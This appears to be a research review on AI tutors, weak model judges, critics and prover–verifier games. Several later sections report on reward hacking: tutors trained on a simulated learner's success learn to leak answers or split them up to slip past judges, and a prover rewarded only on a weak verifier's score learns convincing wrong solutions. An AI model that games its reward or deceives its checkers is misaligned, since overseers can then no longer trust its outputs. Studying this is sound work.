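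Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites similar results for human judges. Their mistakes often happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Debate had less of an advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see, most judges did better with debate, but giving them the article worked better still. On text questions where everyone had the same information, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain, and Gemma 7B did better alone. Asking the judges to reason before answering made no difference or made them worse.

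In the version most relevant to hints, the consultant argued for the answer it considered right, as a tutor model does. On text questions without an article, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, but the judges were about equally likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. A hint filter with this property would be useless (t = f). With debate, the judges noticed the strong model's mistakes much more often but agreed with its correct answers somewhat less often.

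### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged the solution. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions after hearing only the first copy.

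Their score, macro-F1, is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct solutions and one for recognizing wrong ones. Each F1 score combines precision and recall (the share of such solutions that the judge finds). A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly. The last column of the table shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the evidence themselves, first without the critic and then with it:

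| Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in score with the critic | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
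| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairs. The result also depends on the prompt, since the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

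Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as without it. Further rounds of argument did not improve the results. A hint system could copy this with little extra computation by having a second instance of the tutor model criticize each explanation once before a weaker model judges it. But the critic would be as strong as the tutor, so the weaker model would be relying on a strong model's help to check the tutor.

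The strong models also scored higher at judging solutions than at writing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and gave the right verdict on 76% to 91% of the solutions. This gap overstates the support for the argument that checking is easier, because guessing would produce the right verdict half the time but almost never a working program.

### Errors that are harder to see

As tutor models improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder for a judge to detect. Zhou and colleagues found that most of their judges reliably accepted correct answers, whichever model had written them, but how often they rejected wrong answers depended heavily on the writer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges, which came from several model families, showed the same pattern,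 though similarity between the two Qwen models may explain part of this particular drop.

Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. Strong models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks like a correct solution.

Suppose 90% of a tutor's explanations are good and the judge accepts 95% of those. If the judge rejects 68% of the bad ones, precision rises from 90% to about 96%. If it rejects only 17%, precision rises to about 91%, which hardly justifies withholding 5% of the good explanations.

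A stronger judge isn't always more accurate. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy leveled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o had little advantage over the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the writer was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard, because neither judge helped much in those cases. A small judge that performs as well as a large one may therefore still be of little use.

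*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) reports more favorable results for 37 models on 534 items. GPT-4o, several models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agreed closely with human labels. Most of the small models failed, some because they couldn't reliably return a verdict in the required format. However, the labels came from one person, and most of the tasks involved recognizing harmful or sensitive content. A judge can often recognize phishing instructions from the text alone, but it may not be able to tell a wrong diagnosis of a bug from a right one that way.

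### Shared errors

A judge's accuracy matters less than whether it is right where the tutor is wrong. Suppose a tutor model misdiagnoses 10% of bugs, and a judge that makes its own diagnosis of each bug misdiagnoses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, the judge will correctly diagnose 80% of the bugs the tutor misdiagnoses. If the judge instead misdiagnoses every bug that the tutor does, it can't correct any of the tutor's mistakes, even though its overall accuracy is still 80%.

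Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. They called it CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. The other quantity, c_exp, is the agreement expected by chance from two unrelated models that are equally accurate. For questions with k options, it is

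c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. The first term covers agreement on the right answer and the second covers agreement on the same wrong answer.

Suppose two models always answer with full confidence and each gets 80% of four-option questions right. Then c_exp is about 0.65. If they agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. If they agree on everything, including every mistake, κ is 1. If they never err on the same question, they agree on 60% of the questions, and κ is about −0.15. Simple agreement would make accurate models look alike just because they are usually right.

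Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models assess written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

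This can happen without favoritism, because a judge that has learned the same falsehood as the model it is judging will mark that falsehood as correct no matter who wrote it.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Their evidence is correlational and limited to multiple-choice questions. More reassuringly, *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer. The results are compatible, because two models' errors can overlap more than chance would predict and still mostly differ.

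Choosing a judge from another developer helps. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers from their own family than from others, and that verifier gain was largest across families. A smaller model from the same family usually has similar training data, so it probably has many of the same gaps in knowledge as the larger one. Its additional mistakes mainly lead it to reject correct answers, rather than making it more independent of the larger model.

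GPT-3.5 would have had this weakness if Phung and colleagues had asked it to judge GPT-4's explanations. Having it write a program from the explanation reduces the problem, because the test suite that checks the program doesn't share the models' mistakes. If both models misunderstand the slicing, GPT-3.5 may approve of the explanation, but its program will still fail. Belonging to the same model family may even help a simulated learner, because it may follow the tutor's logic more closely. However, the tests detect only mistakes that affect the program, so they missed GPT-4's confusion of strings with lists in the palindrome explanation.

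Differences between a weak and a strong model can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the Burns experiment with 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 tasks, and the strong model gained more when its mistakes differed more from the weak model's. The weak model correctly answered some test questions that the strong model missed even after training on correct labels. A strong model trained on the weak model's labels answered 42% of those questions correctly.

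### Reasoning that helps a weak model

If the outputs that help a weak model are also the ones it can judge, its improvement as a simulated learner would indicate how far to trust its verdicts. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) is the closest test so far. It studied *reasoning traces*, the often very long working that some models write before they answer. Twelve open models produced 84,396 traces for 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic questions from law-school admission tests.

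To measure how much a trace helps, Roytburg and colleagues cut it off at successive points and had a weak model continue from each one. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. *Transfer utility* is the weak model's accuracy averaged over the cutoff points:

TU = (1/|X|) Σ μ(x),

where X is the set of cutoff points, |X| is their number, and μ(x) is the weak models' average accuracy after reading the first x% of the trace. If a weak model fails after reading 20% and 40% of a trace but succeeds after 60%, 80% and 100%, the trace scores 0.6.

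Transfer utility corresponds to aided success, not gain, because Roytburg and colleagues don't subtract the weak model's accuracy without the trace. Leaving out that subtraction has little effect on how the twelve models rank on a given set of problems, because the researchers used only problems that all twelve had solved, so the weak models' unaided success was the same for each of the twelve.

A trace that stated the answer in its first sentence would score 1 because of answer leakage, so Roytburg and colleagues also measured how evenly the weak models' first successes were spread along the traces. In another check, they cut each trace off where the answer first appeared. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals. Longer traces tended to help more, but adjusting for length left the rankings broadly similar (0.73).

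More accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate (81%) but ranked 11th for transfer utility, while QwQ-32B was the second least accurate (51%) and ranked fourth. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third for transfer utility. The twelve models' overall ranks give a correlation of only about −0.17. The published 95% interval, −0.42 to −0.36, is also too narrow, because the study tested only twelve models and a different selection could easily give a different result.

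The rankings depended little on which weak model read the traces. Rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B correlated at 0.90, and those from a stronger model, OLMo-3-7B, agreed with them at 0.80 to 0.96. By contrast, Zhou, Cao and Ye found that small models agreed only moderately about which individual partial solutions were helpful. Averaging over many traces removes much of that disagreement. An instructor could therefore use almost any reasonable simulated learner to compare two tutor models, but the choice of learner matters more when deciding whether to release a single hint.

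Roytburg and colleagues next had weak models judge whether complete traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors, from problems that most of the reasoning models had failed. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion. Precision here means the share of rejected traces that really were wrong, so low precision means many false alarms. The table shows how strongly Phi-3-Mini's precision correlated with the transfer utility of the model that wrote the traces:

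| Problems and errors | Correlation | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, inserted errors | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics, natural errors | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Logic, inserted errors | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Science, inserted errors | 0.77 | −0.09 |
| Science, natural errors | −0.71 | No reliable relationship |

The 0.90 means that the reasoning models ranked in nearly the same order by how much their traces helped as by how precisely Phi-3-Mini could reject their wrong traces. It isn't the share of rejections that were right.

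In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini also caught a larger share of the wrong traces when they came from models with higher transfer utility (correlations of 0.62 for inserted errors and 0.71 for natural ones). In logic, it raised fewer false alarms for those models but did not catch more errors. On the science questions, no relationship remained after controlling for length. This fits the difference between proofs and factual claims, since a weak model can follow a calculation if the steps are there but can't confirm a chemistry fact it never learned.

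The inserted errors give the cleaner comparison because they keep problem difficulty similar for every model. But they may be easier to spot than natural errors, since the reasoning in the trace has to change where the wrong answer is inserted. For natural errors in mathematics, a value of 0.48 among about a dozen models could easily be due to chance.

The larger gap for hints is that Roytburg and colleagues compared models, not individual outputs. A model whose reasoning is generally helpful may be easier to judge because it writes more explicitly throughout, which wouldn't mean that a weak model can judge the particular explanation that helped it. Transfer utility also covers only correct reasoning, so it doesn't measure how a weak model responds to a wrong explanation, which is the case that matters most for validation.

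### Weak critics of strong models

A weak model's critique may be useful even if its verdicts are unreliable. A critic doesn't need to know the right answer to point out that a response ignores an instruction, and it can leave the stronger model to fix the problem. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a strong model answer a question, a weaker one criticize the answer, and the strong one revise it.

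On IFEval, a test of how well models follow precise instructions, criticism from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%, a gain of about three questions. With a different pair of models, accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

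To see whether the quality of the critique mattered, Jin and colleagues took one critique for each question and reused it for all of the strong model's initial answers. The *best* critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the *worst* had done the reverse, where such critiques existed. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of 16 final answers was correct:

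| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| Worst, reused | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| Random, reused | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| New critique for each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Best, reused | 92.4 | 90.9 |

Better critiques led to higher scores on both tests, but scores with the best and worst critiques differed by nine points on GPQA Diamond and only three on IFEval. On IFEval, even answers revised with the worst critiques scored ten points higher than unrevised answers, so much of the improvement there may come from having the strong model reread the instructions. Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique, so they couldn't separate the effect of rereading from the effect of the critiques.

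Counting a question as solved if any of 16 answers is right also rewards variety. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 99% by this measure. A critique could therefore raise the score merely by making the strong model change its answer more often. The gain of one and a half points on a single attempt better reflects how much the critiques helped with science questions.

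Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer as if they had received a good critique. They kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful. This resembles the check on hints with the roles reversed, since here the stronger model tries out the weaker one's advice. But the filter doesn't require the critique to improve the answer, so a critique can pass even if the original answer was right.

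Training raised Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, a smaller model improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell back to 39.3% after ten. The filter needed the correct answers to select the critiques, so these results show that a weak critic's advice can be useful when something else determines whether it worked, but not that the critic can replace a reliable check.

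## Training a tutor on the success of a simulated learner

A filter and a training method can use the same simulated learner and measure of success, but they affect the hints very differently. GPT-4 wrote its hints without any information about how GPT-3.5 would react, so any hint that worked only on GPT-3.5 did so by coincidence. In *reinforcement learning*, the tutor model writes many hints, each hint receives a score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring hints more likely. If the reward is the learner's success, the tutor will learn to produce whatever raises it, including hints that leak the answer and wording that works only on that one model.

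A weakness in the test that hardly matters when the test is used as a filter can shape everything a tutor writes once the tutor is trained to pass it. Suppose one in 100 of a tutor's explanations contains the corrected line of code. A filter based on the learner's success will release those explanations, but they will remain rare. Training will reward them more than almost any others, so eventually most of the tutor's explanations may contain the corrected line.

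### Rewarding success after a conversation

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics tutor this way, with Qwen2.5-7B as the tutor and Llama-3.1-8B as the student. They used 10,000 problems that Llama solved between 1% and 60% of the time without help, which avoided the worst floor and ceiling effects. The two models held eight separate conversations about each problem, each up to 16 turns long. The student began about half of the conversations with an attempt, and the tutor began the rest.

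After each conversation, the student answered the problem several times with the conversation still in its prompt. Judge models then checked whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether its help was suitable. The reward was

R = S − λ if any judge rejected the conversation, and R = S otherwise,

where S is the share of the student's final answers that were correct and λ is a penalty chosen by the researchers. The algorithm compared the eight conversations about each problem and made the tutor more likely to produce the ones that scored above average. The reward doesn't subtract the student's unaided success, but that is the same for all eight conversations, so subtracting it would not change the comparison.

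Whether the penalty discourages leakage depends on its size and on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose seven conversations leave the student with a 40% success rate, and in the eighth the tutor states the answer and the student always succeeds. With no penalty, the eighth scores 1.0 and the others 0.4, so training encourages leakage. With a penalty of λ = 0.75, the eighth scores 0.25, so training discourages it. On a harder problem, where help without the answer raises success only to 10%, the leak would still score higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.10. Leakage has the largest advantage on the hardest problems, where students are also most likely to ask for help.

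On 500 new problems, with the same student model, the results were:

| Tutor | Gain in points | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained without the success reward | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |

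Without a penalty, training tripled both the gain and the leakage. With λ = 0.75, the gain was still more than twice the untrained tutor's, and leakage fell by almost two-thirds. Leaks can account for at most 10.6 of the 25.3 points gained, because they occurred in 10.6% of conversations and each could raise the student's success by no more than 100 percentage points. Leakage did not fall steadily as the penalty increased. It was higher at λ = 1 (18.4%) than at 0.75, so small differences between settings probably reflect chance variation in training.

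The leakage figures also depend on the judge. The tutor might have learned to satisfy the particular judge used in training, which was a Qwen model like the tutor itself, so Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured leakage with Google's Gemma3-27B instead. But tutors trained with a low penalty sometimes gave away the solution in pieces, with questions such as "2+3=?", and a judge might not always count these as leaks.

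How often a tutor reveals the answer also depends on how the simulated student behaves. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) tested three tutor models with an ordinary simulated student and found that they revealed the answer in 4%, 10% and 14% of cases. With a student model trained to extract answers, those rates rose to 70%, 34% and 82%, and the tutor that had leaked least no longer did. A tutor trained only with a cooperative simulated student may therefore reveal the answer when a real student keeps asking for it.

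### Explanations that follow from the question

Instead of using judges to penalize leakage, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, built the safeguard into the measurement of the student's response. Their aim was to produce explanations for training other language models. A 7-billion-parameter teacher model receives a problem and its solution and writes an explanation connecting them. A student model of similar size then reads the problem and the explanation. In simplified form, the reward is

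R = U − λD.

U measures the probability that the student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. It gives a finer signal than counting successes, because an explanation can receive a higher reward even if the student would still usually fail. D measures how much the teacher's probabilities for each word of the explanation differ from those of the student, which has seen only the problem and the preceding words of the explanation.

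D discourages the teacher from pasting in the solution. If an explanation opens with "The answer is 42", the teacher might give "42" a probability near 1 because it has seen the solution, while the student gives it 0.001. That one word would add about ln(1/0.001) = 6.9 to the difference. If the explanation works up to 42 step by step, the student will expect the number by the time it appears. However, D also penalizes useful ideas that the student would not have expected, which may be exactly what a struggling student needs.

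Cetin and colleagues then trained student models on about 17,000 explanations and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science without any explanations to read. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 49.5%, compared with 46.6% for one trained on edited reasoning from much larger models. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the averages were 73.2% and 71.5%. The second difference is slight, and most of it comes from one extra correct answer on a 30-problem test. Still, the explanations helped a model more than four times the size of the one used for the reward, even when it no longer had them to read. Both students and the reward model came from the Qwen family, so the result doesn't show that the explanations would work as well for other model families or for people.

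### The StudentSim chess tutor

Yang and colleagues also tested whether StudentSim, which beat a prompted GPT-5.4 on both fidelity and responsiveness, makes a better training partner for a tutor. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to comment on chess positions. In each training episode, the tutor saw a position and a poor move by a real player, and wrote some guidance. The simulator read the guidance and chose a new move. The chess engine Stockfish supplied the values of both moves, and the reward was based on the improvement:

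M = tanh(improvement / 500),

where the improvement is in hundredths of a pawn and capped at 1,500 in either direction. The tanh function keeps a few huge improvements from dominating the training. An improvement worth five pawns gives M = 0.76, and one worth 15 pawns gives 0.995. The simulator was the general version trained on 100 players, not a copy of any one player.

This reward alone would probably have encouraged the tutor to name the best move. StudentSim's simulators found that move 99.6% of the time after direct correction, which normally names it, but 76.5% of the time after Socratic questions. Yang and colleagues therefore multiplied M by two scores between 0 and 1, one that rewarded a Socratic style and one that penalized false statements about the board, such as placing a piece on the wrong square. If the style score is 0.37, an improvement worth five pawns receives a reward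 of only 0.28.

For comparison, they trained another copy of the tutor with GPT-5.4 playing the student, using M without the two extra scores. They also kept a copy that had no reinforcement learning. Eight competitive players then rated guidance from all three tutors without knowing which was which. The table gives the averages over 74 sets of ratings, covering 30 positions:

| Simulated student used in training | No seriously misleading error | Guidance quality (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers Socratic teaching (1–5) |
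|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor came first on every measure, and the order at the top was the same when Yang and colleagues counted only the three strongest players. But the experiment doesn't show that the better simulator caused this lead. The largest advantages were in accuracy and Socratic style, the two qualities the extra scores directly rewarded. The StudentSim tutor led the GPT-5.4 tutor by only 0.23 points on general guidance quality.

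Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the simulator because the extra scores are computed from its internal activity, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. But they could have let GPT-5.4 choose the moves and still used StudentSim to compute the two scores. They could also have trained with StudentSim's moves and no extra scores. Without these comparisons, the experiment shows only that StudentSim's moves and the extra scores together produced guidance that players rated more highly, and nobody tested whether that guidance improved anyone's chess.

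### Critics trained on the revisions they produce

Research on training critics uses nearly the same design, but a model revising its own answer takes the place of the simulated learner. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* by Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), a critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the model that had written the answer produced five revisions from each critique. A judge model compared each revision with the original answer, in both orders. Each critique's reward was the share of comparisons that its revisions won, with ties counting as half a win.

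In a test with new prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, revisions based on critiques from the small model LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 70.8% on this measure before training. Training the critic on the revisions raised the score to 81.1%, while training it instead on a judge's preferences between critiques raised it only to 72.3%. One of the five models that revised answers in the test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, was not used in training. The trained critics also led to more correct answers on ten benchmarks in mathematics, programming and question answering, so training had improved more than the judge's ratings.

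Models that revised their answers without a critic scored 72.6%, better than with the untrained critic, so a better revision doesn't prove that the critique was useful. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tried to give critics credit only for improvements they had caused. Their judge model was given the original answer, the critique and the revision, and assessed whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the revision followed the critique, and whether the answer improved on that weakness.

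They tested this on writing tasks, for which no automatic test of success exists. Critic and writer were both Qwen3-8B, and the writer's original answers scored 72.33 out of 100. The table shows how much one revision improved them:

| Feedback given to the writer | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general critique for every answer | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
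| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for improvements it caused | 2.78 |

A critique of a different answer is an especially good control because it has the style and detail of a real critique but the wrong content. The same control would work for hints. If a learner does as well with a hint written for another student as with a hint written for it, the hint's content isn't helping.

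Kim and colleagues next trained the writer to prefer its successful revisions to its original answers, then tested it on new prompts without a critic. Its score rose to 75.96 when the critic stayed fixed during training, and to 76.72 when they alternated for three rounds, retraining the critic for the improved writer and then retraining the writer. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, three students preferred the writer from alternating training on 36 and the fixed-critic writer on five. Alternating helped modestly on the benchmark and clearly in the human comparison, which fits the idea that useful feedback changes as the learner improves.

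The same study also shows how much a critic can specialize in one writer. A critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, while critics trained for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 2.75 and 2.29. Most of what these mismatched critics had learned was still useful, but an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters did better than either, raising the score by 3.08. A tutor trained on a language model is far more mismatched to a human student than these critics were to Qwen3-8B.

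### Prover–verifier games

Training can also make a strong model's work easier for a weaker one to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a strong model, the *prover*, to solve grade-school mathematics problems and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, to score the solutions. The verifier is a judge model, not a simulated learner, but training the prover carries the same risk as training a tutor, because the reward depends on a weaker model's reaction.

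The game guards against this by rewarding the prover for solutions that the verifier rates highly, but requiring those solutions to be correct when it plays the *helpful* role and wrong when it plays the *sneaky* role. Each round first trains a verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including those from earlier provers, and then trains the prover against that verifier. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

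Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When they trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people checked them less accurately and more slowly. When they trained it with the game, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to check as before training, and many more of them were correct. People also found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

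The helpful prover's solutions were easier to read but less accurate, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only on correct answers. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

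In another experiment, they removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. The prover learned to write convincing wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those solutions delayed the collapse, and some verifiers eventually withstood the whole training run. Even then, a test with people found no significant improvement in how well they could check the solutions, although this test was also a flawed pilot. The collapse is the clearest experimental example of a model overfitting to a weaker one, because the verifier's scores rose while the solutions got worse.

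The legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) followed a suggestion by Kirchner and colleagues to separate solving from explaining. One model solves the problem, and a second rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. Together the two models solved 56.9% of the test problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. Part of the gap between the two games may arise because the prover in the original game couldn't reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee found the rewritten solutions shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

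A tutor could use the same division of labor, with one model diagnosing the bug and another learning to word the hint. Training the second model on a learner's success would then be less likely to distort the diagnosis. Developers could also train a model in the sneaky role, to write wrong hints that still raise the learner's success. Those hints would reveal weaknesses in the reward before a tutor learned to exploit them.

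### Tests for overfitting to the learner

Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor trained with one simulated student can learn shortcuts that work only on that student, and that evaluation can be circular if the simulated student and the judge favor the same things. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues partly avoided this circularity by changing the judge for the final test. They kept Llama-3.1-8B as the student, however, so some of their tutor's gain could be specific to that model.

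Testing the tutor with learners from other model families would show how much of the benefit of training carries over to them. Suppose the tutor's feedback raises the score of the learner used in training by 11 points before the tutor is trained and by 25 points after. If the gain for three unfamiliar learners rises only from 10 to 12 points, most of the benefit is specific to the original learner. If it rises from 10 to 22, most of the benefit carries over. The comparison has to include the untrained tutor because the new learners may be easier or harder to help.

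Testing the tutor with new simulated learners won't expose answer leakage, since any of them can copy an answer. People who rate the hints without knowing which tutor wrote them can catch leakage, along with false statements and odd wording. The chess players rated accuracy this way, but their ratings also show that the choice of questions matters, because a tutor trained to be Socratic will do well when raters score it for a student who prefers Socratic teaching. Raters should therefore judge some qualities that the reward did not include. Timed tasks like those in the prover–verifier study are a useful addition because they measure what people can do with a text as well as what they think of it.

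The most important test is still whether the student can later solve a new problem without the tutor. Cetin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues ran versions of this test on language models by training them on the help and then taking it away. Adak and colleagues describe a trial with people, in which Chung and colleagues (2026) spent five months testing a high-school tutor that used reinforcement learning to choose the next practice problem. Students whose problems adapted to their work did better on an unassisted final exam than those who followed a fixed sequence. The trial tested the choice of problems rather than the wording of hints, but a similar one could give half the students a tutor trained on a simulated learner's success and the other half the same tutor without that training.
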